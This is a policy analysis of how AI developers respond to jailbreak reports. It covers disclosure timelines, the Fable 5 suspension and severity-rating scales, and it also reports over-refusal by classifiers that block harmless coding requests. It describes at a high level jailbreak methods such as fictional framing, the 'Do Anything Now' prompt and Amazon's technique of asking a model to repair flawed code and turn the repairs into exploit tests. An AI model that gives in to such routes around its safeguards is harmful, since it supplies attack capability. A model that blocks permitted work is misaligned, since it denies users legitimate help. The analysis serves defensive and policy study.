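OpenAI's first response may have had nothing to do with its view of jailbreaks. In the same weeks, the security company Tenable was trying to report a prompt injection flaw that could expose what ChatGPT remembered about a user. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, the company asked for a security contact on 23 December and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. A week later, OpenAI asked for the technical details of the "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain again that it was reporting a security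 issue. Tenable is an established security firm, and companies usually accept reports of this kind of flaw, yet it got much the same treatment as Kuszmar. OpenAI seems to have been bad at sorting reports of any kind that winter.

The fix for Time Bandit may also have been incomplete, which is consistent with calling the jailbreak "mitigated". The technology site DevX reported that it still worked in some scenarios after OpenAI had acknowledged it.

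CERT/CC published a note on the Time Bandit jailbreak under the number VU#733789. Jailbreaks don't get CVE numbers, but the note serves part of the same purpose by letting anyone look up what the problem was, when OpenAI learned of it and what OpenAI said about it.

CERT/CC did the same for a larger group of companies in April 2025. Its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers two techniques, one of which has the model imagine a fictional scenario. Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* lists eight affected services, the five in its title plus Claude, Meta AI and Mistral's. CERT/CC reported that affected companies altered their services, and it also published a statement from DeepSeek.

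Seven months later, DeepSeek didn't reply to the poetry team, though its models had done worse on the handwritten poems than any other company's. The jailbreaks were different, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable. But the lack of reply fits what happened with Time Bandit, and it's unlikely to be because DeepSeek had no one who could answer.

CERT/CC's reputation probably helps, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Gleave's FAR.AI works for many of the leading developers and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. CERT/CC doesn't work for these companies, and it publishes reports, so a company that hasn't replied by publication risks a public record that it didn't respond.

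### Moonshot and the press

In July 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later.

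Moonshot's response became public around the start of October, some nine weeks after the first email, when the company told the BBC that it had opened an internal review and was talking to Mindgard. According to ynet's Israeli news report *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, Moonshot didn't dispute the findings but criticised Mindgard for publishing them. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that Moonshot had known since July and that Mindgard had withheld the key details of the method.

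Garraghan has the stronger argument. Nine weeks is shorter than the usual software embargo, but much longer than Anthropic often needs to adjust its classifiers. A description that leaves out the method gives an attacker little to work with. Waiting longer would not have fixed the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

Ghosh points out in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Mindgard didn't establish whether the information about weapons would work. Mindgard also said that a jailbroken K2.6 might let attackers run code on computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there. That would be a conventional security problem, and Moonshot would bear some of the harm, so the company had a reason to investigate even if it thought the answers about weapons were worthless.

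Moonshot had ignored the poetry team the year before, and that study also got plenty of press coverage. Mindgard's findings were about Moonshot alone, while the coverage of the poetry study was about 25 models from nine companies, and few readers would have remembered Moonshot's part in it.

### Comparing the replies

| Report | Who was told | Who answered, and how fast | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
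| Time Bandit, November 2024 | OpenAI, first by the finder and then by CERT/CC | OpenAI referred the finder to Bugcrowd, then gave CERT/CC a statement within 45 days | Mitigated, perhaps incompletely |
| Two jailbreaks, April 2025 | Many developers, by CERT/CC | Several, including DeepSeek, by late April | Affected companies altered their services |
| Fire and colleagues, May 2025 | Several unnamed companies | Some said "out of scope", others never replied; no dates | None reported |
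| Chemical weapons jailbreak, October 2025 | xAI | Automated reply only | None reported |
| Poems, November 2025 | Nine companies | Anthropic, by the start of December | None reported |
| Network attacks, April 2026 | Anthropic | No reply reported | Still open weeks later |
| Kimi models, July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Review and talks, made public after about nine weeks | None reported |

Only two reports in the table led to a known change, and both went through CERT/CC. Record-keeping could partly explain this, since CERT/CC asks companies what they have done and publishes their answers, while a professor who gets no reply has no answer to publish. Seven reports are also far too few to separate the effect of the sender from that of the flaw, the year or the number of companies involved.

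In the other five cases, most of what is known comes from the finders. Two of them, Mindgard and DexAI, sell testing of AI systems, so they stand to gain from a story about careless developers. Finders who got a prompt and grateful reply also have less reason to tell a newspaper about it, so the table probably makes developers look less responsive than they are. The table also leaves out people who don't report the jailbreaks they find. According to The Irish Times, some hoard a jailbreak so that the companies won't block it before they have had a chance to use it.

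A company that doesn't reply to a report may still have blocked the method, and its lawyers might prefer that it stay silent. The person who reported it could run the old prompts again, but if they no longer work, the cause may be a new model that is better at refusing in general.

Researchers could get a better answer by holding back some of their prompts. Suppose the Italian team had sent each company ten of its poems, chosen at random, and kept the other ten. If only the ten it sent stopped working, the company must have read the report and blocked those poems. If all 20 stopped working, the company had either made a broad fix or released a new model, and the team would not know which. It would still know that its poems no longer worked. For most of the reports in the table, nobody has published whether the jailbreak still works.

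## The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model, and their findings reached the White House. The US government restricted the model three days after its release, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for nearly three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number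 of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the release.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection. Officials later accused Anthropic of ignoring a 2 June executive order on voluntary oversight of powerful models. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, Anthropic released Fable before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it.

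On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about the jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spoke to the White House by phone. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios, which doesn't name them. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials who decided to block access, and that President Trump approved the decision.

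On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export controls can treat giving a technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

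Mythos came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government let Anthropic restore it to some US organisations on 26 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His wording fits the view of someone familiar with the events, who told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

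### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris has written the only detailed outside description of Amazon's paper. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and has also criticised the NDAs in AI bounty programmes. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper.

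By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs.

A repair shows where the flaw was. A script that tests the repair may also have to attack the old version, to show that the attack no longer works on the new one. Anthropic says that in one case Fable produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris calls a test script. Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, already known flaws.

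After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't block. It classifies repairing simple or known flaws as benign, finding flaws that other tools can find as low risk, and developing exploits as high risk. By that list, Amazon's researchers made a benign request and, at least once, got a high-risk result. Moussouris mostly judges the request, which defenders make every day. The government was presumably more worried about what an attacker could do with the answer.

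### How serious was it?

The order gave no details of the government's concern, and that day Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Axios' sources say Amazon's report showed how to reach some of Mythos's abilities that threaten national security. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as such a threat, because they hadn't reached Mythos's level.

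Anthropic replied that the flaws described in the report were easy to find. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the report itself gave attackers almost nothing new. But they don't show what else the method could have done, which matters even if the reported output was of little use to attackers. Amazon's test code contained known and planted flaws, so testing on it couldn't show whether the method would make Fable find difficult flaws that other models miss. Researchers could test this by running the method on code with such flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes used the flaws in Amazon's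 report.

Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thinks Fable did what it should, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she has opposed broad export controls on security tools for years. But she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic wasn't paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement had inflamed tensions.

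About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do but not about what Amazon found. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether the order was about national security "or something else", given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

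Officials also disliked Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. How fair this criticism is depends on how long Anthropic had known about the problem. Kahn reports that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, or why Amazon tested Fable. If Amazon started testing after the public release, Anthropic had at most two days before the calls to Washington. Software companies usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published. But Amazon is a Glasswing partner and may have had access earlier.

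### Amazon's interests

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. But its own Nova models compete with Claude, and a rival could have used the report to damage Anthropic. Nothing published shows that Amazon did. The calls from at least five other companies suggest that Amazon wasn't the only one worried, although some of those companies may have been competitors too.

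A simpler explanation is that Amazon didn't want to be selling Fable if an attacker used a weakness that its own staff had found. Amazon's public statement doesn't settle the matter. The company said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, whereas Axios' sources say that Amazon called the government.

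Much of what the parties claim has not been independently confirmed. CAISI, in the table, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

| Claim | Who makes it | What outsiders have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak reached abilities that threaten national security | Amazon, according to Axios' sources | No published test |
| Weaker models can find the same flaws | Anthropic | Moussouris and the open letter agree, but report no tests of their own |
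| The fix blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the new safeguards, but hasn't confirmed this figure publicly |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by 30 June | Anthropic | Outside testers searched for one, but Anthropic is the source for the result |

According to Anthropic, CAISI agrees that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is somewhat awkward for the government, since CAISI is part of the department that restricted the model. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and CAISI's overall assessment doesn't show how serious this one was.

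### The fix and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the few remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it.

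When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws, so an attacker looking for them may lose very little unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The fix is more useful if the technique could have got something more dangerous out of Fable, a possibility that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't rule out.

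The extra protection inconveniences harmless users. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably safe so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and it had already given Fable a larger one than any earlier model. On the day Fable came out, security experts were joking about how much it refused. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

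Moussouris had warned that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this happened. If Anthropic's figure is right, it did block the technique, so she was too pessimistic about whether a fix was possible, but she was right that it would weaken the model for defenders. A programmer who asks for help with a faulty login page may now get an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model. That is better than no answer, but he may be paying for Fable because Opus 4.8 couldn't solve the problem.

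She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards stricter so that the government doesn't single them out, though attackers could switch to foreign or downloadable models. She gives no evidence that other developers have tightened their safeguards, but they now have a reason to, because a minor jailbreak might take a product off the market, while a classifier that annoys programmers probably won't.

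Anthropic has since made it easier for some defenders to avoid these classifiers. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer safeguards, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The programme has three tiers:

- The Defense tier is for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, as can security teams and people who maintain open-source software.
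- The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on computer systems, but only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, which partly answers Moussouris's complaint that most defenders would never get access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* also lists independent bug bounty research among the permitted uses. But verification does little for programmers who aren't security specialists, and they are the most likely to trigger a classifier while debugging.

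### A new way to report cyber jailbreaks

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced a channel on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that make Fable help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

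Sources disagree about whether researchers are paid for their reports. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls the channel a bug bounty and says researchers use HackerOne to earn rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it "uncompensated", which is probably right, because Anthropic's announcement only invites researchers to submit jailbreaks for review.

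Anthropic also promised to have a team watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing, so officials may hear about a jailbreak that someone reports to Anthropic.

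The channel came with a draft scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is. As of 22 November 2026, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft and still invited reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne. In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it has received or how quickly it has dealt with them.

### Pressure or severity?

Anthropic's biology programme, by contrast, pays for jailbreaks but requires an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. They write that the company had a strong incentive after the suspension to show that it had a credible way of handling reports.

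The timing supports them, since Anthropic announced the channel and the end of the controls in the same post. Earlier, it had treated cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons more alike. Anthropic was interested in both for its invite-only bounty in 2024, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

Anthropic's handling of the Amazon report is stronger evidence. The company called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, yet it had trained and tested a special classifier within 18 days of the order. The loophole that LayerX reported in April, which let users persuade Claude to attack networks, was still open weeks later. That loophole sounds at least as serious as Amazon's finding, but it hadn't led the government to restrict a model. Anthropic had some reason to be more careful with Fable, which is more capable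 than the models it was selling to the public in April. But the company said the Amazon technique didn't give access to those additional capabilities.

Outside pressure explains the channel's timing better than its terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, already let people who found software flaws publish their findings and warn other companies on much the same terms. Anthropic seems to have extended these rules to cyber jailbreaks. Officials alarmed by one jailbreak probably would not have insisted that finders be free to publish the next, and an anxious company might well have chosen more secrecy. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the goodwill of the security experts who had just defended it, many of whom would expect terms like these.

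When someone publishes a software flaw, its owners can repair it. Anthropic similarly writes that defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. A published answer about making a pathogen more dangerous gives the public no comparable way to protect itself. This difference justifies keeping answers about pathogens secret, even if a cyber jailbreak could do just as much damage, but it does not justify the broader secrecy that the NDA imposes.

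Biology is also somewhat more open than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal biology jailbreaks found outside the bounty. That was three months before the suspension, so Anthropic started accepting those reports without an export-control order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to go further and open a biology channel on the same terms as the cyber one. If Anthropic did so without a similar crisis over biology, that would be good evidence against their explanation.

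## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

When Amazon's finding on Fable 5 reached Washington, Anthropic said the finding showed only minor flaws, while officials saw a threat to national security. The two sides had no common scale for comparing their views. Anthropic published a draft scale when Fable returned. On 3 July, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described the draft as a way to help companies and governments discuss these risks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a similar framework.

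Developers also need a scale for triage, or deciding which reports to deal with first. Every fix takes staff time and may block more harmless requests, so some jailbreaks will have to wait. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every jailbreak. If some jailbreaks always remain, developers have to rank them, though the proof doesn't mean that the remaining ones will be easy to find.

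### The score that software companies use

Software companies rate flaws with CVSS, the ten-point scale on which Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw scored 9.3. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need first, and how much they could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw that doesn't affect any of those three gets a zero, however easy it is to exploit. Most jailbreaks would therefore get a zero, even those that help someone write ransomware, because the damage happens on other people's computers.

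Security teams have found CVSS a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber says it measures severity "in a vacuum", without considering whether attackers are using a flaw or can even reach it, and cites research finding that ranking flaws by CVSS alone is no better than picking them at random. A newer score, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Companies that use it can get the same reduction in risk with about an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS, and now uses a decision procedure that considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

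Developers of hosted AI models could check whether attackers are already using a reported flaw more easily than most software companies could, because every attack passes through their own servers and they can search their records for the jailbreak. But neither of the new scales has a separate score for this.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, "Informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer works out the level by adding up marks on four axes:

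- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top mark, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or makes experts much faster, and that could do severe damage.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw gets 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
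- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps secret, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, not the skill at prompting that ease of weaponization covers. A jailbreak that takes a week of expert prompting may still give a professional hacker something that no other tool can. Poor output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the three.

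If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and works on every task on the first try. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the reviewer may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another open problem.

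Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today scores zero, because every security scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker now has other ways to find the flaw.

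### The Forum's version

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 keeps Anthropic's four factors under slightly different names (Kumari, *Explained*). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports how the scores combine.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
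| How far the gain extends | Breadth: the number of targets, tasks and kinds of attack | Capability scope: how broad or powerful the capability is |
| How easy the jailbreak is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Marks | Up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 for each factor |
| Overall rating | The total, unless capability gain is 0 | Severity combined with likelihood, within limits set by capability gain |

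The change to the overall rating matters most. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers only slight help but works on many tasks, takes no effort to use and is all over the internet. With each factor marked from 0 to 3, it gets 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. Another gives experts powerful new help on many tasks and is easy to use, but hardly anyone could find it, so it gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. A plain total treats the two as equally serious. Under Anthropic's draft, a reviewer could raise the second jailbreak's rating but not lower the first's.

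In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The ceiling should keep the first jailbreak below the second. The floor prevents a jailbreak with a large capability gain from getting a very low rating because it is narrow, hard to use and still secret. Anthropic's draft let reviewers decide whether to raise the rating in such cases, and the Forum has made it a rule.

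The discovery factor may have changed as well. Anthropic gives a 0 to a technique that a trusted finder keeps secret, which is a reasonable way to measure the danger on the day of the rating. But this means a finder who thinks the company is ignoring him can raise his jailbreak's rating by publishing it, and one who stays silent under an NDA helps keep his own report a low priority. Kumari describes the Forum's factor as how easily others could find and reproduce the technique, so the finder's silence should matter less under that wording.

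The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find flaws that no other model can, and the developer rates it high but doesn't fix it. Six months later, a competitor releases a model that will find the same flaws for anyone who asks. If the developer rates the jailbreak again, the capability gain is 0 and the report drops to the bottom of the list.

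Anthropic's rule against lowering a level may not prevent this. It stops a reviewer from going below the calculated score, but the Log4Shell example implies that a later calculation can produce a lower score. If an old report did keep its level, it could stay rated high while a new report of the same jailbreak scored zero.

There is a good case for letting the rating fall. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere loses little when one developer blocks him, but the block may still hinder honest programmers. Anthropic argues that when many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find it too, so that defenders can repair it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects some of today's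 advanced capabilities to become commonplace. With a fixed baseline, developers would still be restricting those capabilities years after everyone had them.

This reasoning fails if several developers apply it to each other's models. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models and no other tool gives the same help. Each company could count the other two models as existing tools, rate the capability gain from its own as 0 and leave the jailbreak unfixed. Attackers would then have a dangerous new capability available from all three models. When Anthropic first outlined its criteria in June, it counted "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools. It is unclear whether such a model counts only if it gives the help without a jailbreak.

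The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* reports that its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, including jailbreaks. When rating how serious a jailbreak is, the Forum could leave out any help that itself depends on a jailbreak. Its members could also rate a shared jailbreak once for all the affected models.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, treats shared jailbreaks in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a jailbreak that affects more companies:

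Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and *F* how fully the answers provide the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and gets answers with 80 per cent fidelity scores 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a rating doesn't fall just because a competitor releases a better model. But the jailbreak would also get the same score if all its answers were already in a public library.

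Another problem with the Log4Shell example is that it rates a jailbreak by one thing the model found. The model might remember Log4Shell from its training data, or, as with Amazon's technique, the same jailbreak might also uncover serious flaws that nobody knows about. Anthropic accounts for this in its list of what its classifiers should block, where finding flaws that other widely available models can't find counts as high risk.

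The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that common industry practices might help. A company that rates a jailbreak could at least publish the date and the tools it used for comparison, and keep the report open if the rating later falls. Others could then see whether the rating fell because the company fixed the jailbreak or because a competitor caught up.

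### Companies that score themselves

Anthropic drafted its scale with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell AI models themselves. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that Anthropic wants to set rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber considers a scale drafted by developers a sensible start, but warns that if they also own and maintain it, it will have the same credibility problem as software companies' own scoring systems.

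It would prefer an organisation with a wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already working on AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws that is now at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author acknowledges that he is one of the project's founding members. The others include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST, so developers would still have a voice.

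Even if an independent organization owned the scale, the developer would probably rate reports about its own models, as software companies often do with CVSS. The developer can run the jailbreak on a copy of the model without safeguards, and it knows what its monitoring has caught. It can also start immediately, whereas an outside panel would first need access to the model and to some dangerous answers. For the worst jailbreaks, speed matters more than an impartial rating, and outsiders could still review the rating afterwards.

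Anthropic's rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a report. But the rule applies only after the marks have been given, so a developer can still give capability gain a 0, which makes the other three marks irrelevant. Outsiders will find that mark the hardest to check, because they need to know what both the jailbroken model and every comparable tool can do.

The Amazon case shows how much a rating can depend on capability gain. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce the same exploit points to a capability gain of 0, and so to CJS-0. Officials who believed that the jailbreak reached some of Mythos's abilities would have rated it high. The scale probably wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about capability gain, which outside experts could have tested.

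### Only cyberattacks

Neither scale covers help with biological or chemical weapons, which is a problem because one jailbreak can unlock several kinds of harm. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on almost any forbidden request, whether about hacking or chemistry. A reviewer using either scale would rate only its help with hacking.

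Cyberattacks are a reasonable place to start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. A reviewer can also measure capability gain fairly safely by running a model's exploit on a test computer and checking whether a scanner or a weaker model could have produced it. Nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen this way, and a published comparison with existing sources might show an attacker where to look.

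A scale for rating jailbreaks can be public even if the evidence behind a rating stays secret. Anthropic grades answers in its biology bounty with a rubric that it keeps private. 0DIN has been more open about its scoring. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended that scoring in March to chemical and biological threats, illegal drugs and other harms. The scoring measures how much forbidden content an answer contains, so someone would still have to judge whether the content gives an attacker anything new.

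Even for cyberattacks, the four factors leave out what the model is connected to. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can usually do less damage than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers, even if the technique is the same. According to Kumari, Microsoft says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. A developer can't know how every customer has set up the model, so it makes sense to publish one general rating and let customers adjust it. Resilient Cyber doubts many will, because most organisations never made the same adjustment to CVSS scores.

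## Independent testers who publish rankings

A severity scale doesn't oblige a developer to fix anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable. Gleave gave an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. When FAR.AI shows one developer what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, the developer says fixing it is "not on our roadmap". Another developer, shown the same kind of output, calls it "P0", meaning top priority.

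In July 2026 FAR.AI began publishing a comparison of the developers' safeguards. A company can easily ignore a private email, but a public comparison may be harder to ignore because customers can ask why its model is much easier to break than a competitor's.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's researchers combined more than 60 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team tried them on four models with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

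The team filtered the attacks in stages because trying every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million conversations. An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a field, then on half of 24 new ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, counts an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it then works on at least 75 per cent of all 72 requests in the field.

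The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

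For cyberattacks alone, finding a jailbreak for Grok cost only $24.

The cost is what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's software would pay to use the model, so a cheap model looks weaker than an expensive one that is equally hard to break. But price differences can't explain why the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the others.

Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough harmful detail. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2 per cent of the failures as successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would give an attacker any new help, so its ranking doesn't measure capability gain.

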